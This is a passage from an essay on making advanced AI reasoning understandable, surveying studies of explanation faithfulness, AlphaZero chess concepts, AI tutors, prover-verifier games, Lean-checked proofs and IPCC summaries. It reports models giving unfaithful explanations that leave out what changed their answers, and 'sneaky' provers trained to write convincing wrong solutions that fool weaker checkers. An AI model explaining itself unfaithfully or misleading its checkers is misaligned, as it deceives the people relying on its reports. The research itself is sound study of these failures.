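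Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to make a model's explanations faithful by rewarding it for mentioning a factor only if the factor had changed its answer. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan did this, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then add that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit, its explanation earns the reward by mentioning the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation earns the reward by leaving the secrecy out.

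They trained two 8-billion-parameter models and measured the correlation between whether a factor changed a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. A model scores zero if it always mentions the added word or never mentions it. Scores were near zero before training. Afterwards the best was 0.664, and one model reached 0.691 on questions from a set it had not seen in training. If half the factors mattered, and the model omitted a factor that mattered as often as it mentioned one that didn't, a score of 0.664 would mean its explanations were correct for about 83% of the factors.

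Cheah and colleagues also tried a simpler training method, in which the models learned to predict whether an added word would change their answer. The models became good at this but still didn't mention the words in their explanations. So a model may be able to identify an influence on its answer when asked, but still leave it out of its explanation.

The improvement did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama 3.1 became somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion. Training on opinions did not help it with random words, and the other model, Qwen3, showed no such transfer. A lender could not assume that a model trained this way would disclose that an applicant's sex had affected its decision, unless the lender had tested that factor too.

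### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Of 790 correct answers, 185 had unfaithful reasoning, and of 393 wrong answers, 189 had faithful reasoning. The experts judged by visible signs, such as skipped steps or reasons that ignored part of the evidence. They could easily have missed unfaithful reasoning that read smoothly, so the true number of unfaithful explanations may be higher.

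Readers without that training seem to do worse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Such explanations may make people less likely to notice the error. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a patient may find technical vocabulary convincing where a doctor would notice that the model had invented something. Measures of how convincing an explanation is therefore depend on whom the researchers ask.

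Language models could also put a faithful but technical explanation into plain words and adjust the vocabulary and detail to each reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues support this use but warn that the model may leave out or invent causes, and want a separate step to check the simplified version against the original.

It may be better to treat a model's explanation as an argument to assess than as a report of how the model reached its answer. A doctor who receives arguments for and against a diagnosis can compare them with what she sees in the patient and decide for herself. A claimant, however, gets her refusal letter only after the agency has made the decision, so she is not using the explanation to decide.

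## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Researchers could teach people to follow more of a system's reasoning instead of shortening it to what they can already follow. This kind of teaching starts with lies-to-children, but a later teacher has to know the fuller theory, and no such teacher exists for superhuman reasoning. In chess, researchers tried to solve this by getting the lessons from the system itself.

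The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that don't appear in human games and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world. Chess suits this experiment because centuries of play have left a good record of what people know, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

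### Finding a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position and suggests moves, with a search that follows the promising moves further ahead. For any position, the researchers could therefore see the line of play AlphaZero chose and others it had searched and rejected.

They assumed that AlphaZero preferred a line because it had more of something, such as active pieces, or less of something, such as lost pieces. They also assumed that this "something" corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers. To find it, they looked for a list of weights, or vector, *v*, such that

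*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ is the network's internal state at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ is its state at the same step of a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality points the other way. From the vectors that fit, the method picks the one with the smallest weights in total, ignoring signs, which tends to set most of them to zero. (The search has to exclude a vector made up entirely of zeros, which would fit anything.)

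Suppose the internal state had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would fit, because they score the preferred line 5 and the rejected line 3. But the weights (0, 0, −1) would fit too, with scores of −1 and −4. A second rejected line with the state (2, 4, 0) would rule out the second set of weights, which would score it 0, above the preferred line's −1. The first set would still fit, because it would score the new line 4, below the preferred line's 5. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones for this reason.

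The method finds only concepts that the network represents linearly, so it may miss others, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts, while their method looks for one.

### New and teachable concepts

Most of the vectors found this way have little use, because they represent a familiar idea or apply to only one position. The researchers began by choosing positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

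They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network:

1. They collected other positions where the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes.
2. As a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes.
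4. They tested it on the rest.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much more when it trained on the prototypes. It also got better at random positions, so some of what it learned was more general than the concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions each set of internal states covered. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from the directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original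 candidates.

"New" therefore means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already know a "new" concept but seldom get to use it. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also found many human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

### What the grandmasters learned

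All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, apparently counting the repeats.

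| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), put the fourth player's final score at 44%, which matches 7 out of 16. Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

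One concept was to provoke a small weakness and exploit it much later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of this detour becomes clear a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. With the pawn advanced, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can confirm that the pawn makes the difference by working through both versions on a board.

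The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He or she called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". (The researchers kept the players anonymous.)

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that a player may have overthought a puzzle. Each round had only four puzzles per concept, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes the score by 25 percentage points.

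Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, their counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

### Limits of the chess study

The study of the grandmasters had no control group, although the researchers did compare lessons on the concept with lessons on random positions when they taught a network. Seeing a dozen surprising moves may simply have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway.

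Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero plays better than any human and anyone who doubts a move can play on and see what happens. But a player could learn to guess AlphaZero's moves without understanding why they are good. In a decision about child protection or a flood barrier, agreement with the system would be much weaker evidence of being right, because such decisions have no outcome as clear as checkmate.

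The players also had to supply the reasons themselves, because the method produces only positions and moves. The researchers and the grandmasters wrote descriptions afterwards, and the researchers warn that theirs may not capture the full depth of the concepts. In one concept, AlphaZero breaks off a promising attack and regroups on the other side of the board, and the researchers could label it only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A grandmaster's account of a move may be an excellent reason to play it and still be a false report of how AlphaZero found it, just as Claude gave a false report of how it added when it said it carried the one. The researchers also looked for links between their concepts and ones that already have names. They linked the concept with the bishop to controlling space and recapturing pieces, which is a start on checking the descriptions.

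The pupils were four world champions, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. Badano and Bonotti count a reason as accessible if a person of normal capacities could have learned it, and the champions' success is poor evidence of that. The study does show that a few people can partly learn reasoning that was at first beyond everyone. Those people could then check a system on behalf of others, as climate scientists do with climate models.

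### AI tutors and ordinary students

Trials of AI tutors give some idea of how well machines can teach people who aren't grandmasters. They cover school and university subjects, where humans already know the answers, so they test teaching, not the discovery of new ideas.

In a two-week trial at Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared a custom AI tutor with a well-regarded physics class, with students switching between the two (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024). Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, reports that the trial included 194 students, and that those using the tutor learned over twice as much as those in class, in less time. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), adds that they also felt more engaged and motivated. The researchers had built the tutor on the same teaching principles as the class. According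 to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they recommended it for a first introduction to difficult material, so that class time could go to harder skills.

The results were worse in a larger trial at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students practised maths problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had the solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

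| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks only | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | That they had done no worse than the first group |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | That they had done better than the first group |

Each AI group's score is the first group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tutor. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores.

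Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. But they concluded that the main problem was not its mistakes but that students had relied on it instead of doing the thinking that would have prepared them for the exam. If so, a tutor that never made a mistake could do the same harm.

An agency that explains its decisions through a chatbot could face a similar problem. A citizen who can ask the chatbot about every step may follow each answer as she reads it, but later be unable to say anything about the decision to a lawyer or tribunal.

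Newer studies mostly report small or uncertain gains. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of simulated surgery (268 participants) and found a small advantage for AI tutoring over expert instruction, but rated the evidence as low certainty. *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* reports that medical students in Sri Lanka liked using AI with a tutor's guidance, but median scores rose from 4 to 7 in both the AI group and the comparison group. The AI group improved slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

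Tailoring also has a mixed record. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes four studies that compared adaptive tutors with non-adaptive ones in high school physics, and three found no significant difference. In one of these, 72 students spent a class period using one of two versions of a program. One version split every step of a problem into smaller steps, and the other did so only where a student's prior knowledge suggested it was necessary. The study was short and small, but it is a reason not to assume that a tailored explanation teaches more than a standard one.

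### Feeling that one understands

The Turkish students misjudged their own learning. This matters for public justification because citizens who receive an explanation usually judge for themselves whether they have understood it. A pilot study with medical students, *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, found a smaller gap between perceived and actual learning. Students who prepared with a custom chatbot rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 5, against 3.9 without it, a clear difference. On a later recall test they scored 1.7 out of 2 against 1.5, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also did better in group discussions, which partly supports their higher ratings.

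In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named a common mistake of this kind the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how each one works. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to bake something. People rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they seldom discover that they can't, whereas they often find out whether they know a capital city.

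People tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, such as a zip, more than their knowledge of facts, such as the name of a capital city. Understanding a complicated system's decision is more like understanding a zip. A citizen who reads a clear paragraph about why she lost her benefits may sincerely say that she understands the decision, but this is weak evidence that she does, because she might be just as confident if the paragraph had left out the main reason.

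The grandmasters were tested on new cases, which is stronger evidence of understanding. In the flood barrier example, an official could ask a resident which town would get the barrier if the harm downstream of Town A rose from £30 million to £45 million. Going by the government's short account, she would say Town A, but the system would choose Town B. Both would learn that the explanation had left something out, however clear it had seemed. Asking her to explain the choice in her own words would be less useful, because she could restate the government's account perfectly.

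The official would still need to find out which factors to vary. For superhuman reasoning, Schut and colleagues' method may help, since they took their test cases from AlphaZero's internal states instead of thinking them up. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. A citizen could similarly vary the facts of her case and see how the decision changes, to test her own suspicions as well as the official's.

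A resident who passed the test would know how the system behaves but might still object to how it weighs flooded homes against building costs. The grandmasters didn't have this kind of disagreement with AlphaZero, because they were also trying to win. A grandmaster who saw that an odd bishop move led to a better position had a reason to play it.

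## Rewriting mathematical proofs for weaker readers

Mathematicians, like chess players, largely agree on what counts as success, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A system with superhuman reasoning could therefore find a proof and then rewrite it so that a weaker reader could check it. Researchers have trained language models to do this with school math problems. In 2026 the same task arose in research mathematics, when AI companies began publishing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

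### Prover-verifier games

The *legibility* of reasoning is how easily a less capable reader can follow and check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that ordinary training can greatly reduce it. They trained one of OpenAI's models on school maths problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

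Their remedy was a game, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how convincing each one is. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it earns most for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Each round has three steps:

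1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and start again.

If *v* is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, the ideal result meets two conditions:

- *Completeness:* for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is right and *v* = 1.
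- *Soundness:* for every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, *v* = 0.

Real models only approximate this. In one late-round example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution adds up the areas, rounds up to whole gallons and splits the bill correctly. But it calculates 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

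Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the untrained model, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. In a smaller pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though the researchers suspect learning or fatigue affected that result.

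The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports scores of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. At those rates, the helpful prover, whose solutions people can check, makes twice as many mistakes.

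The game also needs a verifier of the right strength. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times weaker than this range, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With one as strong as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work. People could likewise be too weak to check superhuman reasoning.

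### Separating the solver from the translator

A legible solution lets a reader check an answer, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the first model's work into a readable proof. They thought this might reduce the legibility tax. It would also avoid training the chain of thought to look good, which might teach a model to hide its intentions.

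Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a *solver* to get right answers and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites each of the solver's solutions and gets the highest reward when it keeps the solver's answer and convinces the verifier. A sneaky translator gets the highest reward when it convinces the verifier of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee show the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid it.

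Let *r*(*v*, *q*) be a translator's reward, where *v* is the verifier's score and *q* is 1 if the translator did its job and 0 if it didn't. The rewards follow two rules:

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for any *v*₁ and *v*₂

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂

So a translator always gains by doing its job, however unconvincing the result, and gains more if the verifier is convinced. Kim and Lee look for an equilibrium, in which the verifier first commits to a way of judging, the translators respond as well as they can, and neither side could gain by changing. They prove that the translator in any equilibrium is faithful in their sense, meaning that it keeps the solver's answer, and that its work is checkable:

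- If the translator changed the solver's answer to some problem, it would earn more by changing it back. So it always keeps the answer.
- If some wrong solution could convince the verifier, the sneaky translator would write it, and the verifier would do better to judge differently. So no such solution exists.
- If the verifier doubted a right translation, it would lose points that it could have kept. So it accepts them all.

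If the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects the translation. The reader at least learns that something is wrong, whereas a translator rewarded only for convincing people would try to hide the error.

The proof assumes that the verifier can use any strategy, including judging every solution perfectly. Few weak readers can do this, so training may never reach the result the theorem describes. Kim and Lee tested how close they could get, using 7-billion-parameter language models as solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

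| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee caution that the single prover may have done so badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the honest translations generally got shorter and better structured. But Kim and Lee did not study human readers, so it isn't known whether people find these translations easier to check.

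Their definition of faithfulness is also much weaker than the usual one, which concerns the reasoning behind an answer. A translator could replace the solver's argument with an invented one for the same answer and still count as perfectly faithful. This may be an improvement for a sum, as with the school method that Claude described. But if a benefits agency used such a translator, the translator could correctly report that a claim was refused and make up the reason.

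### Readable text that skips steps

Suppose a solution includes the sentence "The first 50 odd numbers add up to 50², so the total is 2,500." The sentence is clear and true, but a weaker reader who doesn't know that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² has to take it on trust. That reader needs to see that the odd numbers from 1 to 99 form 25 pairs (1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on), each adding up to 100.

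Someone who judges only whether a text is clear may not notice such gaps, especially if they can fill them in themselves. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore measure whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. They take a chain of thought that led a strong model to the right answer, show a weak model the first part of it, and ask the weak model to finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer parts. The average accuracy is what they call *transfer utility*:

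transfer utility = average accuracy of the weak models over every length shown

For example, suppose two strong models solve the same set of problems, and weak models continue their solutions with these results:

| Share of the solution shown | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out each step | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Skips the hard step | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% | 50% |

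Both solutions end with the right answer, and the one that skips a step might well be more pleasant to read. But it gives the weak model little help until it states the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this measure to more than 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law school logic questions. They also tested how well weak models could judge whether a chain of thought was right, and the last two columns show the results for maths. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a weak model misses mistakes or raises false alarms.

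| Model | Own accuracy | Transfer utility rank (of 12) | Checkers' score on inserted mistakes | Checkers' score on natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.832 | 0.470 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning was among the least useful to weaker models, and weak checkers often misjudged it when the errors were the model's own. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate models, had the highest transfer utility.

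Longer chains of thought also tended to transfer better. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens per problem, while Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 and ranked seventh. This is a problem for an agency that wants to send citizens a short paragraph, which may leave out steps they need.

Once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, transfer utility no longer predicted how well weak models could check reasoning in graduate-level science. They think the small models lacked the facts they needed. Someone who doesn't know whether a premise is true can't find out by following the later steps. The study did not test human readers, so transfer utility shows what helps a small language model, which may differ from what helps a person.

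### Proofs checked by computer

A research proof is far harder to check than a school problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that the company's attempts at ten specialist problems were hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI has since relied increasingly on Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Authors can mark an unproved step in Lean with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI's formal proofs of ten results in August did not contain it.

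Like the verifier in the prover-verifier game, Lean's checker verifies proofs it could not find itself. It is much closer to sound than a small language model, because clever wording has no effect on it. A proof in Lean is therefore legible to a simple program, even if no person can follow it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, so for more than half, readers had only the manuscripts.

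Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of publishing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others and said that its own audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credits outside experts with finding the error. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

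Many of the manuscripts were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026).

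Another case shows that people can have good grounds to accept a proof they don't understand. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Five outside physicists assessed the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the theorem as stated in Lean matched the original problem. The formal proof runs to about a million lines of code, and the version in ordinary mathematical prose is 1,147 pages long. The physicists "do not claim to fully understand" the prose version.

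The physicists compared two statements of a problem, which people can do, and left the million lines to a computer. If they compared the statements correctly, they have an excellent reason to believe the result. They would need a good exposition to learn why it is true or to use its ideas elsewhere.

### When the proof and the paper differ

Even comparing the statements takes care. In ordinary arithmetic, *a* − *b* is negative whenever *b* is larger than *a*. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and it defines 2 − 3 as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof is valid, but a reader who thought it was about all whole numbers would be wrong. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

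A bigger gap can open between the formal proof and the paper that explains it. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version. Scientific American reported on the day of the claim that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

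In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two versions. They report in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the paper claims a stronger inequality than the code proves. Lean has therefore not checked the paper's inequality, so a reader can't use the certificate to support it.

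The result probably stands. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the paper could correctly explain why the theorem is true without explaining the proof that the computer checked. But if the paper's version of the lemma is wrong, its explanation would fail even though the theorem would still be true.

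Kim and Lee's measure would not detect the mismatch. It would count the paper as a faithful translation because the paper and the code reach the same conclusion. Hansen's team found the mismatch by comparing intermediate steps, which they could do because OpenAI had published both versions. For the Yang-Mills proof, OpenAI's committee had published only the Lean code by the time Mint reported its verdict, so outsiders could not make the same comparison.

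OpenAI has released very little about how its model found the proofs. It published the ten August results with a document in which, according to Willison (2026), a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning. Outsiders can't compare this post hoc account with the original reasoning. In October it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, which leaves 362 without any. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises clearer papers in future and funding for workshops to help people understand the major results.

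According to Scientific American, mathematicians who read OpenAI's August paper found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Lean could confirm that an argument was valid but not show where its ideas came from.

Mathematicians have confirmed some AI results. In May, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a well-known archive of Erdős's problems, later put his name to a paper verifying the disproof, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work. Human review of newer results is falling behind. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture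 about which calculations are inherently hard. Three independent programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

### What a proof checker can't settle in politics

These cases could encourage someone who wants to justify superhuman decisions to the public. Five physicists relied on standards that mathematicians share to accept a result without following its proof. A citizen who accepts those standards could do the same. Her reason would even be accessible in Badano and Bonotti's sense if she could have learned to read the theorem and understand how the checker works.

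Some public decisions are close enough to mathematics for this to help. If the law sets a formula for a pension, a computer could prove that an agency had applied it correctly to a person's contributions. The agency could then explain the calculation in plain words, and a pensioner who didn't follow the explanation could still rely on the proof.

But in the flood barrier example, a proof would settle much less. A checker could confirm that the system had calculated the two towns' scores correctly, but not that its forecast of the harm downstream was right, or that damage to homes should count the same as building costs. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it gives someone who reasonably rejects a premise no reason to accept the conclusion.

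Prover-verifier games have a similar limit. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because they knew the right answer to every problem, and they expect the method to be less useful where such answers are hard to obtain. Flood predictions can eventually be checked against real floods, but there is no agreed answer to train on when people disagree about how to weigh homes against public money.

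Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding a prover simply for writing convincing solutions to school maths problems. The prover eventually learned to write solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, but fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. The researchers could often make later verifiers better at rejecting wrong solutions by training them on the prover's solutions, but only because they knew which ones were wrong. A government that trained a system on residents' approval of its flood barrier explanations would have no such list of right answers to correct the system with.

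## Summaries of climate science and research papers

No program can certify a climate forecast the way a computer can check a proof. Governments that want such forecasts rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose scientists assess published research and condense it for people who will not read the research itself. Its Summary for Policymakers is an example of a short official account of reasoning that few people can follow.

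### How the IPCC shortens its reports

The IPCC published its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) between 2021 and 2023. The volume on physical science has more than 2,000 pages, and its Summary for Policymakers has about 30. A technical summary is between the two in length.

| Layer | Who is responsible for it | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | Lead authors, who are scientists | Accept them as a whole |
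| Technical summary | The leaders of the working group, with the scientists | Accept it along with the chapters |
| Summary for Policymakers | The working group's co-chairs, who prepare the drafts | Approve every line |

The IPCC (2013) defines acceptance in its rules of procedure as agreement that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. An accepted report must carry a notice on its cover that governments have not approved it in detail.

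Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments also comment on the policymakers' summary. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers, so anyone can see what a critic objected to and how the authors replied.

Scientists also attend the session where governments approve the summary. According to the IPCC (2024), their presence ensures that any change agrees with the full report. GERICS's guide *IPCC AR6 made easy* adds that the authors decide whether a government's amendment is scientifically correct.

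Sometimes the authors change a chapter to fit the summary. After governments have accepted the chapters, the rules allow substantive changes only where needed to make them consistent with the summary. This could look like rewriting the evidence to match the conclusion, but the authors have to give the Panel a written list of these changes, and outsiders can compare the finished chapters with the published drafts.

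### One statement and its chapter

The 2021 summary gives 0.8 °C to 1.3 °C as the "likely" range for how much human activity warmed the planet's surface between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07 °C. It then lists section numbers, including 3.3, which is in the chapter on human influence.

The technical summary compares this range with the 1.06 °C of warming observed over the same period. The policymakers' summary puts that comparison in a footnote.

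The chapter explains that the range is based on three studies, which used different methods to separate human influence from natural changes. It averages the three central estimates to get 1.07 °C, then uses a range wide enough to contain the 90% range of every study. It calls the result only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance of at least 66%, presumably to allow for errors that the three methods might share.

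The short version therefore omits that there were three studies, that they differed slightly, and that the authors deliberately claimed less than any one of them did. It also omits that all three combined temperature records with climate models, which a reader who distrusts such models would want to know. But a scientist with the same doubts can follow the reference, read the three studies and dispute their findings.

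### What readers take "likely" to mean

The IPCC gives each of its likelihood terms a numerical range:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
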